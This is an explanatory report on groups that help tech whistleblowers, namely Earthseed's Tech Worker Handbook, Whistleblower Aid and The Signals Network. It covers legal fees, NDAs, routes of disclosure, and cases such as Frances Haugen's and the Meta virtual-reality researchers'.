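# Earthseed and the groups that support tech whistleblowers: the Tech Worker Handbook, Whistleblower Aid, The Signals Network and Psst.org

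## Earthseed and the Tech Worker Handbook: free information for people deciding whether to speak out

Earthseed is a consulting firm that Ifeoma Ozoma founded in 2020, after she left a public policy job at Pinterest. She published the Tech Worker Handbook under Earthseed's name. The handbook is a free website for tech workers deciding whether to speak out about something they have seen at work.

People deciding whether to speak out need several kinds of help, and seldom find them in one place. They need information about their options and a lawyer who can apply it to their case. Those who go to the press need a safe way to reach reporters and some knowledge of security, because their employer often owns their laptop and phone. They may need money, since losing a job in the United States often means losing health insurance too, and they need emotional support through a process that can take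 years. The Handbook mainly provides information, while Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law office, provides lawyers. The Signals Network supports people who have gone to the press. Psst.org holds concerns in encrypted storage until other people report something similar.

In this report, an insider is a current or former worker with non-public knowledge of a company, whether or not they have disclosed anything. A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, usually their employer, to someone able to act on it. Many insiders have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share information the employer treats as confidential. Retaliation is punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or harassment. The law forbids retaliation only for protected disclosures, which are those made to a recipient, and about a subject,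 that the law covers.

In legal representation, a lawyer acts for a named client and owes that client loyalty and confidentiality. With some exceptions, attorney–client privilege prevents others from demanding as evidence what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice. Often several insiders share a concern but none acts because the first to speak bears most of the risk, which is called the first-mover problem. One attempt to solve it is an information escrow, in which a third party holds a person's report and acts on it only when an agreed condition is met, such as a second matching report.

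### Pinterest and the Silenced No More Act

Ozoma had held policy jobs at Google and Facebook before Pinterest. At Pinterest she worked on issues including vaccine misinformation and the promotion of slave plantations as wedding venues, according to Connecticut Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'* (2021). When the company declared support for Black Lives Matter in June 2020, she went public with complaints of racism and sexism there. According to The Root, her complaints included unfair pay, a colleague who had posted her private details on hate sites, and the company's failure to act. Aerica Shimizu Banks, a Black co-worker who had also resigned, spoke out with her.

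Ozoma had signed an NDA that allowed Pinterest to sue her for discussing harassment or discrimination there, and by her account the penalties would have bankrupted her. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), an official analysis of the bill she later championed, uses her case to show an oddity in the law. California had restricted secret settlements in 2018, but only for claims based on sex. The committee's staff wrote that Ozoma would likely not have faced the risk of being sued if she had complained only of sexism. The 2018 law did not protect her because she also complained of racism.

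Senate Bill 331, known as the Silenced No More Act, extended California's protection for workers who speak about sex-based harassment or discrimination to other grounds, such as race, religion, age and disability. Senator Connie Leyva introduced it with the backing of three outside groups, known in California as sponsors: Earthseed, the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 7 October 2021. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021), a settlement made from 2022 onwards cannot stop a worker from disclosing the facts of a filed claim of workplace harassment or discrimination on any protected ground. Employers also can no longer use the agreements that workers sign when they leave, often in exchange for severance pay, to stop them from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Any clause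 that limits what workers can say about working conditions must state that they keep this right. "Unlawful acts" includes harassment and any other conduct the worker has "reasonable cause to believe is unlawful".

A coalition of thirteen business groups objected that the bill would "essentially eliminate" severance agreements, since employers pay severance partly to protect their reputations. The committee's staff acknowledged that the agreements might become somewhat less valuable to employers, but pointed out that a company could still pay departing workers to promise not to sue and to keep its trade secrets.

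That reply also shows how much the Act leaves out. Employers may still protect trade secrets and confidential information that involves no unlawful act. A settlement can contain an NDA if it resolves a discrimination dispute before anyone files a formal claim, or if it was negotiated over a complaint that the worker raised only through the company's internal process. Employers may also forbid criticism of anything lawful. The committee's staff gave the example of a restaurant owner, who can make workers promise not to say that the hamburgers taste bad but cannot stop them from revealing that the meat is spoiled, because selling spoiled meat breaks the health code. An insider who thinks a technology is dangerous may well have no protection under the Act. However grave the danger, it helps only if the worker can reasonably say that some law forbids what the company is doing.

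### Taking the Act to shareholders

The Act protects workers in California, but technology companies employ people elsewhere too, so Ozoma went to investors. She told Hinchliffe (2022), in *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs*, that a company that must follow the rule for its Californian staff has little reason to withhold the same protections from everyone else. She formed the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition with the Minderoo Foundation, the investment consultancy Whistle Stop Capital, and Open MIC, which organises shareholder pressure on technology and media companies.

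The coalition worked with shareholders to file proposals at companies including Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and IBM for each company to publish a report on the risks of what the campaigners called concealment clauses. In *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses*, Floberg reports from Open MIC's side that six proposals reached a vote. Floberg counts majorities at Apple (50%), IBM (65%) and Twitter (69%). At Meta, 62% of independent shareholders voted in favour, but insiders held enough votes to defeat the proposal. Salesforce agreed to extend the Act's protections to all its US employees, and the shareholders withdrew their proposal there. Microsoft, Twilio and Expensify announced that they would stop using such clauses, and Alphabet and Apple made commitments in their statements opposing the proposals.

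Floberg reckons that hundreds of thousands of employees gained the freedom to talk, a remarkable result for a campaign by a handful of small organisations. But Floberg describes this as freedom to speak about unlawful workplace behaviour, so the reform did little for someone worried about a company's product. At least one company's promise, Salesforce's, applied only in the US.

### How the Handbook came about

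Ozoma told Hendrix (2021), in *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, that after she spoke out she received "probably thousands" of messages, from doctors and lawyers as well as tech workers. She could not answer them all, and she assumed that many more people never dared to write. Reporters asked her for help too, since they could not properly advise their own sources. She said that none of the information was new, but nobody had put it in one place.

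Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for the work. The plan at first included more than a website. Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021), a set of slides from a public event that February, describes two tracks, the guides and a set of relief funds to cover therapy, insurance premiums and medical bills for people who had lost their jobs by speaking up. The firm was still working out the scope of the funds. The website that followed belongs to the first track. It has a budget template that helps workers see how long their savings will last, but no relief fund.

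The Handbook appeared on 6 October 2021, the publication date listed for its PDF legal guide, Ozoma's *US Tech Worker's Handbook* (2021). This was the day before Newsom signed the Act, and just as Frances Haugen was coming forward about Facebook. Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers* reported the launch. Anyone may copy and adapt the text if they credit it and share the result under the same open licence.

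The Tech Worker Handbook has four guides. The Signals Network wrote the legal guide after months of interviews, according to its *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*, with lawyers and whistleblowers including Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. Lioness, a firm that helps workers bring their stories to the press, wrote the media guide, which covers what to expect from a reporter, how to stay anonymous and what proof a news outlet will want. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Media* names Ariella Steinhorn and Amber Scorah as its authors, and Scorah later went on to Psst.org. In the third guide, *Security*, the consultancy Elite Strategy Global wrote about physical safety, and Matt Mitchell, a hacker and security researcher, wrote about digital security. Mitchell starts from the premise that all companies track their workers in some way. For the last guide,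 the Whistleblowing International Network, an association of whistleblower support groups, helped workers tell their stories in their own words.

Ozoma addresses warehouse handlers, content moderators and custodians as well as senior engineers in *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*. She also insists that the site is not a how-to or a call to blow the whistle.

### What the legal guide teaches

The PDF edition of *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a legal guide from The Signals Network, starts with 51 questions for workers to answer before doing anything, and covers the law later. Some questions are practical, such as how much they have in savings and what happens to their immigration status if they are fired. Others are harder, such as "Would I be okay not working in this industry again?" The guide also includes templates for keeping records and building a team of supporters.

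Its most useful pages concern lawyers. A worker who searches for "a whistleblower lawyer" may easily hire the wrong kind, and The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* distinguishes six:

- An employment lawyer deals with discrimination, retaliation, NDAs and severance, and should be one who represents employees and not employers.
- A reward-programme lawyer files tips with regulators that pay for information.
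- A First Amendment lawyer helps a client to talk to the press, stay anonymous and avoid a defamation suit.
- A campaign or social movement lawyer builds public support.
- A criminal defence lawyer protects a client who might face charges.
- An intellectual property lawyer works out whether the documents in question contain trade secrets.

One disclosure can call for several kinds of lawyer. An engineer who takes internal test results to a newspaper might want a First Amendment lawyer to advise on talking to the reporter, an intellectual property lawyer to advise on sharing the results, and an employment lawyer to advise on how the employer might respond after publication.

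Clients usually pay a lawyer in one of three ways. With an hourly rate, the client pays only for time spent on the case, but the lawyer can run up the bill. A flat fee makes the total predictable, and suits a small, well-defined job better than litigation of unknown length. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of whatever money the client wins, and nothing if the client wins nothing. This share is typically 40% of the reward in cases under the False Claims Act (the US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government), 30–33% of the reward in cases before regulators, and 30–40% in employment cases. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials Whistleblowers Glossary* (2021) gives a similar general range of 33% to 40%.

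The lawyer's share comes out of what remains after expenses. If an employment case settles for $200,000 and has cost $20,000 in expenses, a lawyer charging 40% receives $72,000 of the remaining $180,000, and the worker keeps $108,000. That is expensive, but a worker with no salary could not have paid by the hour. According to the guide, contingency may be the only option for some workers, but it leaves the lawyer with little financial reason to keep going if the employer will not settle easily.

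### The worker with a danger to report

According to the guide, a lawyer cannot take a case on contingency unless it is likely to end in a payment to the client. Otherwise, the worker must pay by the hour, agree a flat fee or find a lawyer who will act pro bono (for free). This advice takes up a few sentences in a list of tips, but it may be the most important passage in the guide for an insider whose concern is safety.

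An engineer might believe that an AI system her company is about to release could seriously hurt people, but know of no law that the release would break. She still has her job and nobody has punished her, so she has no damages to claim. She also has no prospect of a reward, because the programmes that the guide covers pay for information about such things as securities violations, tax evasion and fraud on the government, not about hazards. A lawyer working for 40 per cent of whatever she recovered would therefore earn nothing. Yet she needs a lawyer now, to read her NDA and tell her which documents she can safely keep and whom she can approach. A flat fee would suit such a limited job. Fifteen hours at an assumed $400 an hour would cost her $6,000 before she had spoken out.

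Her prospects would be better if the facts were different. If the company told investors it had run safety tests that it never ran, she may have a tip for the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a reward lawyer may take an interest. If it gave the same false assurance to a federal agency that bought the system, the False Claims Act may apply. Readers can look for such facts using the guide's early questions, which cover whether an incident breaks a law, a regulation, a company policy or the rules on what shareholders must be told. If the company fires her for reporting what she reasonably believed to be unlawful, she may have a retaliation claim. In California, a court can then make the employer pay her lawyer under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

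In each of these cases, though, the money comes only after a deception or an injury. Contingency fees can't pay for advice to a worker who has only a danger to report and has not yet been harmed, which is when good advice could do the most to keep her out of trouble. This is hardly the guide's fault, since it follows from how American lawyers earn their living. But the guide only mentions pro bono help, which she still has to find, and one directory it recommends, that of Taxpayers Against Fraud, is for reward cases.

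### Limits, age and use

Nobody behind the Handbook can represent a reader. The legal guide carries a disclaimer that it offers no legal advice, and reading it creates no lawyer–client relationship and therefore no privilege. The guide does say that talking to a lawyer does not breach an NDA, and The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, a later leaflet drawn from the guide, repeats the point. This is valuable because a frightened worker may believe the opposite. But the assurance covers only conversations with lawyers, and a worker who confides in a friend or a union organiser may not have the same protection.

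Parts of the text are also out of date. In August 2026 the introduction, The Tech Worker Handbook's *Legal*, still gave The Signals Network's caseload "as of September 2021". *Contributors* says the Silenced No More Act "will allow" workers to speak, and presents Ozoma as head of Earthseed. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that nobody has systematically revised the site since its launch, although Ozoma meant it to be a "living document". Anything that depends on current law or on who works where is worth checking. The self-assessment questions and the account of legal fees have probably lasted better than the rest.

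The Handbook's age matters somewhat less given Ozoma's purpose, which was to gather scattered information and point workers to people who could help them. She told Hendrix that anyone wanting one-to-one help should go first to the contributors. The legal guide was meant to save "even one worker" from an unnecessary error. It may well have done so, but there is no good public evidence either way, and the number of people who made a better decision because of the Handbook is unknown. The available signs of use come from organisations, not workers. The open licence allowed The Signals Network to build British and Irish editions with local partners and money from Luminate, as its *Tech Whistleblowing Guides* records, and Donestech to repost the introduction as *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*.

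Earthseed seems to be no longer active, though the website it produced remains. In June 2022, Hinchliffe reported that Ozoma was working through the firm. But Kapor Center's *Ifeoma Ozoma*, a staff biography still online in August 2026, lists her as Director of Technology Policy at Kapor Center Advocacy and describes Earthseed as her previous work. It doesn't mention a formal closure.

Ozoma has become more pessimistic about speaking out. In *Breaking the Code of Silence*, an interview published in January 2026, Ozoma and De Angelis (2026) discuss why it has become harder. She suspects that companies have used mass layoffs to remove people who complained. The protections she fought for exist only in certain states, and the federal agencies that handle labour complaints have lost many of their lawyers. In her judgement, these agencies are now as likely to side with the employer as with the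 worker. She said advocates must be careful "not to ask people to martyr themselves". If she is right about the agencies, the Handbook's chapter on working with regulators, written in 2021, now needs to be more cautious.

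## Whistleblower Aid: a nonprofit law office that represents insiders

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law office in Washington, D.C., that offers legal representation, security and practical help to the clients it selects. Workers who have a danger to report but no damages to claim need someone else to pay their lawyer, and donors provide nearly all of Whistleblower Aid's income.

John Napier Tye and Mark Zaid founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017. Tye had run the internet freedom section at the US State Department, where he learned in a classified briefing how the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' emails and calls without a warrant. In 2014, with Zaid as his lawyer, he took his concerns to inspectors general and to the intelligence committees of Congress. Tye said in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that he spent about $13,000 on lawyers and knew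 he was lucky to be able to pay. Zaid told Gizmodo that the two men particularly wanted to help national security staff, some of whom had got into legal trouble after giving classified documents to the press.

The office started with very little money. Stiffman reports in *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, Whistleblower Aid Sees Uptick in Informants* that Tye worked without pay at first. The office's tax filings, quoted on Siviq, a nonprofit finance site, show that he collected $427,980 in deferred salary in 2020 and forgave the rest.

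### How the office chooses clients

Applicants write through SecureDrop, an anonymous messaging system that they reach with the Tor browser, which hides their internet address. On its *SecureDrop* page, Whistleblower Aid asks them to describe the wrongdoing, how they learned of it, whom they have already told and whether anyone has retaliated. They can leave their name out of the first message, but they must prove who they are before the office will advise them. The lawyers represent nobody until both sides have signed a retainer agreement. The office says that attorney-client privilege covers an applicant's messages even if it turns the case down. It generally sends refusals within two weeks and deletes the messages 30 days later.

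A complaint should include a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality" by a company, an agency or someone in charge of one. "Abuse" is a broad term that might cover a worker's concern about a dangerous product. But the office can refuse anyone, and Zaid told Gizmodo that it sometimes turns people away because their goals are unrealistic. He also said that whistleblowers are often wrong, especially in the intelligence services, because each sees only a small part of what is going on. He thinks they should still report their concerns to someone with the authority to check them.

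For clients it accepts, Whistleblower Aid has advertised secure devices, media coaching, counselling, help finding a new job, and temporary support with rent or a mortgage. All of this is free unless the office recovers a monetary reward.

### Who pays

The office took in $1.36 million in 2024, 98% of it from contributions, and spent $2.14 million, according to ProPublica's *Values United*, which lists the office under its legal name. At the end of the year it owed about $517,000 more than it owned. Its income had peaked at $3.7 million in 2022, the year after its most famous case, then fell by two thirds in 2023. A whistleblower's case can last for years, so a prospective client has good reason to ask how the office would pay for the later stages.

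Some of Whistleblower Aid's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, whose firm Omidyar Network also paid for the Handbook. He gave it through Democracy Fund, a foundation that he alone finances, according to Democracy Fund's *Financials*. Democracy Fund's *Grants Database* lists $300,000 for the two years from December 2020, then three one-year grants of $200,000, the last of which ran to November 2025. The grants total $900,000 and cover five years without a gap. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* repeats a smaller figure from Politico, $150,000 in 2020, which may be one year's share of the first grant. The Hewlett Foundation was another large donor, and its *Whistleblower Aid* (2024) records $100,000.

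Omidyar is a prominent critic of large technology companies, so a client might wonder whose interests come first. Zaid advises whistleblowers to make sure that the people guiding them have no agenda. As a safeguard with lawyers, he points to their professional duty to protect the client's interests, which publicists and donors do not have.

### The March 2021 workshop

Whistleblower Aid also has a documented link to Earthseed through an online workshop for tech workers on 25 March 2021. Tye and Ozoma took part, along with the law professor Veena Dubal and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. AI Now Institute's *How Tech Workers Can Blow the Whistle* (2021) introduces Ozoma as Earthseed's founder and warns viewers not to join from a work device. The topics included reasons to go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)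 first, then Congress, and only then journalists.

The Handbook appeared six months later, but Whistleblower Aid is not on its contributors page or its list of legal reviewers. The Signals Network's companion leaflet, *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials How to Work with Lawyers* (2021), suggests three support groups that can refer workers to lawyers, but Whistleblower Aid is not one of them. This is a pity, because the office might help readers who cannot find a lawyer on contingency.

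### Frances Haugen and the investor argument

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, contacted Tye in the spring of 2021 through a mutual connection. She had access to tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’*, and wanted legal protection and a way to release them. Their first call lasted about 20 minutes.

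Tye first advised Haugen to file with the SEC, which polices what companies tell investors. She hesitated because she did not want to be the company's adversary. He told her that filing would trigger the protections against retaliation in the federal Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts, and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act. By October she had filed eight complaints.

Haugen was worried about harm to society, but it is not obvious which law a social network breaks when its product makes teenagers miserable. Her lawyers instead complained about what Facebook had said. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors. If Facebook said publicly that it was making progress against hate speech while its own research showed otherwise, and the difference mattered to investors, the statement could violate securities law even if the hate speech itself was legal.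 Reporting the misleading statement to the SEC could then be a protected disclosure under Dodd-Frank, whereas reporting the harm alone might not be.

Tye told Gizmodo that the complaints alleged misrepresentations about hate speech and covered Instagram's effect on teenage girls, limited moderation in languages other than English, and Facebook's role in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They also alleged that the company had misled investors about its advertising and user numbers.

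Whistleblowers' protections and potential awards depend on which agency they report to. According to a comparison by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the SEC pays awards and investigates retaliation, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, offers only confidentiality. An SEC award is between 10% and 30% of the sanctions when these exceed $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Protection does not depend on receiving an award. Tye said that everyone who files is entitled to it, even if the SEC never brings a case.

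The interviewer, Julia Angwin, asked whether laws against retaliation still covered Haugen, who had left Facebook in May 2021. Tye expected that they would, because courts had read similar laws that way, but he had no precedent under Dodd-Frank. He was more certain that no employer may stop a worker from communicating with the SEC or Congress, and said that Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook stated this. He still feared a frivolous lawsuit, which could ruin her even if Facebook lost. Haugen had also given documents to The Wall Street Journal, and the right Tye described does not obviously cover disclosures to a newspaper.

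The investor argument also does not cover every danger that an insider at an AI company might want to report. If the company had openly admitted that its safety tests were weak, or had said nothing that internal results contradicted, an engineer there would have no misleading statement to report, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

### Congress, the press and the bill

Haugen first wanted to stay anonymous. Tye told her that this was reasonable, but that she could not stay anonymous and also have a public voice on policy. She chose to speak publicly. She had picked her own reporter, Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. On 3 October 2021 she revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and two days later she testified before a Senate subcommittee. Her written testimony, *Statement of Frances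 Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), called for outside researchers to have full access to Facebook's data.

A sizeable staff supported these appearances. Whistleblower Aid hired three law firms, a public relations firm and temporary workers, who redacted the documents before they went to Congress. It also paid for hardware, security and travel. Zaid said media experts prepared clients for interviews, even teaching them where to look when talking to a camera. The Hill reported that Luminate, another of Omidyar's organisations, handled Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. Luminate later funded the Handbook's British and Irish editions.

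By 9 October 2021 the office had paid out "well over a quarter million dollars" on the case, Tye told The Markup. Whistleblower Aid's public appeal, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, raised $67,114 from 1,071 donors, at most about a quarter of that sum. Tye explained that the office cannot tell donors about a case until most of the work is done, so it has to spend the money first. Spending this much on a case also limits how many people the office can help. Eight cases at $250,000 each would cost nearly as much as it spent in all of 2024, including salaries.

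### Six researchers and Meta's virtual reality

Whistleblower Aid later represented several clients in another case about Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta. On 14 May 2025, two current and four former employees submitted a joint disclosure to Congress about the safety of children using Meta's products, especially its virtual-reality headsets. The disclosure became public in September. Whistleblower Aid (2025) announced that the six had also filed with the SEC and the FTC, and that they accused Meta of deleting or doctoring research that showed children exposed to grooming, sexual harassment and violence. They said that managers told researchers to stop asking about harm, and that one researcher who felt uneasy about this was told to "swallow that ick".

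The six also made the investor argument, saying that Meta's leaders had lied to shareholders about child safety. They had a more direct complaint too, based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The six said that Meta knew such children were using its headsets.

Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified on 9 September 2025. In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley said that Sattizahn was rated as exceeding expectations in a March 2023 performance review. Grassley said that Sattizahn warned his leadership that October that Meta was violating the children's privacy law, and that the company fired him six months later. Grassley also said he had introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers in the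 AI industry.

Meta replied that the examples were "stitched together" to fit a false story. According to a senator's follow-up question in Sattizahn (2025), it also denied that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said that they never edited results. But The Washington Post quoted a 2023 message in which a Meta lawyer advised a researcher, "due to regulatory concerns", to avoid collecting data that showed children using the headsets. Meta's denial is less reassuring in light of this message, because few employees would feel free to ignore a lawyer's advice even though it is not a veto.

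Whistleblower Aid and Grassley both count six whistleblowers. Some press reports counted four, probably referring to the people the disclosure called Alpha, Beta, Charlie and Delta. Alpha and Beta were Sattizahn and Savage. The other two former employees were still anonymous in July 2026.

### Two dismissals

Charlie and Delta were Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, the two who still worked at Meta. In January 2026 Meta told DeFriez that he would lose his job on 20 March. It dismissed Sevedge on 20 May. Both men then gave up their anonymity in a 1 July letter from their lawyers to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grassley (2026) attached that letter to his own letter to Meta.

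According to the lawyers, Meta had been trying to identify the two since the disclosure became public. In November 2025 it asked Sattizahn for their names during a lawsuit that New Mexico had brought against the company, and the court upheld his objection. Meta tried again when it cross-examined him in February 2026. (A jury later found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million.)

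But Meta may have been able to identify the men without Sattizahn's help. The committee had published their declarations, which described their roles and the concerns they had raised internally. The Washington Post had quoted a message sent to DeFriez personally, and had shown Meta the original when asking for comment. Meta also logs which employees open which files, and at least one document that the men gave the committee carried a watermark code unique to one employee. Tom Devine, a veteran whistleblower lawyer, warns in The Tech Worker Handbook that "so often, the evidence is your signature." Privilege prevented the men's lawyers from revealing who their clients were, but the documents still contained clues, and without the documents the senators would have had much less reason to believe the men.

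Meta told DeFriez that he lost his job because of a "re-organization". His lawyers say that, as far as he knows, he was the only person on his team to be let go, and they say the same of Sevedge. Grassley's letter includes only the lawyers' side, and in it he asked Meta to respond to the allegations by early August 2026.

When The Washington Post's article appeared, DeFriez shared it on Meta's internal platform, and the human resources department deleted his post. He complained, and his manager told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. They spoke between September and the end of 2025, so the monitoring began between February and May of that year, quite possibly before he had disclosed anything to Congress. Meta may have wanted to get rid of him for what he said inside the company. That might still be unlawful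 retaliation, but his lawyers would have to argue it differently.

Whistleblower Aid represents DeFriez and Sevedge in their whistleblowing, including their help to congressional investigators, while a private firm, Katz Banks Kumin, represents them over their employment and dismissal. Even a client of a well-connected nonprofit may therefore need other lawyers when the employer retaliates. Their lawyers gave the two men a lawful route to the Senate and are there to contest their dismissals, but both men had lost their jobs before anyone could test whether Meta had broken the law.

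## The Signals Network: support for sources who have gone to the press

The Signals Network is a small American nonprofit that supports people who take information about their employers to journalists. Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded it in 2017 to look after sources so that reporters could concentrate on reporting. At the time, reporters were losing stories for lack of such support. According to GIJN, the investigations director of the German newspaper Die Zeit recalled at least three that collapsed because he and his colleagues could not guarantee their sources' legal, physical or psychological safety.

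For some years The Signals Network also coordinated investigations among news outlets. In 2020 it brought several outlets together to examine plasma collection machines made by the US company Haemonetics, and in 2021 it coordinated work by four European outlets on conditions at Huawei. It stopped offering this service after 2022, according to its *TSN Past Media Collaborations*. The Tech Worker Handbook's chapter *Working with the Press*, which the group wrote, still refers readers to the group's coalition of news outlets.

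### What the protection programme offers

The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* lists six kinds of help: legal representation, psychological support, digital and physical security, advice on dealing with the media, grants, and help finding work afterwards. The group's own lawyers can represent a client or find an outside lawyer. As at Whistleblower Aid, a person becomes a client only after signing a retainer agreement.

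People can ask for this help before they have spoken to a reporter. The programme is open to anyone who has publicly disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, "a threat or harm to the public interest" that they learned about through work. The threat or harm does not have to be illegal, so an engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful product could qualify. But the group decides case by case whom to help, and it warns that no one can rely on its support in advance.

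Grants come from a separate fund with a slightly stricter test. The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund* requires applicants to have disclosed wrongdoing, or to be disclosing it, to the press or a public authority. They need not be receiving any other help from the group. Staff first assess each application, then three members of the group's boards decide, with the executive director's approval.

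The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes the fund for workers at AI companies in its listing *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*. The fund can pay for lawyers, relocation, therapy and short-term living expenses, with a preference for costs not yet incurred. A worker can make first contact anonymously and without a lawyer, but needs one for the formal application. AIWI also reports that dozens of people benefit every year, which seems high given that 13 received money in 2024, according to The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025).

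### Who pays

Foundations and individual donors pay for all this. The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) gives a budget of $738,000 for the year to June 2026, including $434,000 for staff. The direct costs of the protection programme account for $105,000, less than half of what Whistleblower Aid had spent on Frances Haugen's case alone by October 2021.

The largest known grants come from the MacArthur Foundation, which awarded $300,000 over two years in 2024 and $600,000 over three years in 2026, according to MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network*. The Signals Network's *Donors and Financials* lists Omidyar Network, which paid for the Handbook, and The New York Times Company among its supporters. Because newspapers need sources, a prospective client might wonder whether a group with a newspaper publisher among its donors would ever advise silence. The group says it has helped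 some people decide to wait or not to proceed at all, but those cases are confidential, so outsiders can't verify this.

### Daniel Motaung and Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Daniel Motaung was a recent university graduate in South Africa when he applied to be a content moderator at Sama, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts from a Nairobi office. Motaung (2023) recalls in *Daniel Motaung* that he had no idea what the job was. He spent hours a day viewing graphic material, including beheadings, for about $2 an hour. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and severe depression. In 2019 he tried to organise more than 100 colleagues to demand better conditions, and Sama fired him.

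The public learned of this in February 2022, when Billy Perrigo reported it in TIME magazine. The Signals Network's *Impact* credits the group's legal support with enabling Motaung to speak to Perrigo safely. The group also helped a second source for the article. Motaung has said that he could not speak out earlier because "I had no one in my corner before The Signals Network". This is a testimonial on the group's own website, but it fits the dates, since more than two years passed between his dismissal and the article. The group later provided psychological support, and Motaung went on to address British members of parliament and a UNESCO conference. In May 2023 he spoke at a meeting of more than 150 moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, who had gathered to vote on forming a union.

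His lawsuit has gone much more slowly, and four years after the article it had still not reached trial. In 2022 he sued Meta and Sama in Kenya for human trafficking and union busting, with the backing of Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against it, but lost that argument in February 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024, according to the case history from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The employment court postponed a further ruling due on 12 February 2026 without setting a new date, as reported in Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

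The Signals Network could make it safer for Motaung to talk and help him cope with the consequences. But it became involved too late to save his job, and whether he receives compensation is up to the courts.

### Mark MacGann and the Uber Files

Mark MacGann, by contrast, was a well-paid senior executive at Uber from 2014 to 2016 and its head of public policy. In 2022 he released more than 124,000 internal documents on the company's lobbying and its treatment of drivers. The documents went to The Guardian and to 42 media partners of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, in 29 countries.

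The Signals Network gave him legal and advocacy support. The advocacy probably mattered more to him than to most sources, because he wanted to change the law. In October 2022 he urged the European Parliament to back a directive on the working conditions of people who find work through apps like Uber's. He later testified to lawmakers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands.

MacGann had been one of the lobbyists, and has said, "I helped sell a lie." Legal advice can limit the risks such a source takes by speaking, but it does not settle how much blame he bears for what he discloses. The disclosure also came six years after he left Uber, too late to change many of the decisions described in the documents.

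### Why the press and a regulator are different in law

In American law, a whistleblower's protection depends heavily on who receives the information. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. Boeing fired two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court held that the Act did not protect them, because the press is not on that list. The Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

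The same is broadly true of NDAs. They cannot stop a worker from reporting a violation of federal law to the government, but they may well cover a conversation with a reporter. In its leaflet on NDAs, The Signals Network goes further and says they do not bind when information is "manifestly in the public interest", though it concedes that this is open to interpretation. A worker would be unwise to rely on that statement when giving documents to a reporter. The leaflet also quotes Jodi Short, a law professor, who says that the threat of court alone is enough to silence most employees.

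Reporters can offer source protection, which means keeping a source's name secret. Some outlets will fight a subpoena or pay fines before they give up a name, while others lack the money or the will. The Tech Worker Handbook advises sources to ask which kind they are dealing with before handing anything over. It also advises asking when the reporter will approach the company for comment, because the employer may then start looking for the source. Source protection provides only secrecy, so it is no defence against a lawsuit or dismissal if the employer works out who talked.

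Going to the press first can also cost a source money. Rastello reports in *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* that the SEC recently refused an award to a whistleblower who had tipped off the media before telling the agency. A person who files with the SEC through a lawyer can stay anonymous and still be paid.

European law gives press sources more protection, with conditions. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a worker who publicly reveals a breach of the EU laws it covers if she first reported it to the authorities and they failed to act. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation. But employers who retaliate often face few penalties or none, according to a Transparency International report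 that Rastello cites.

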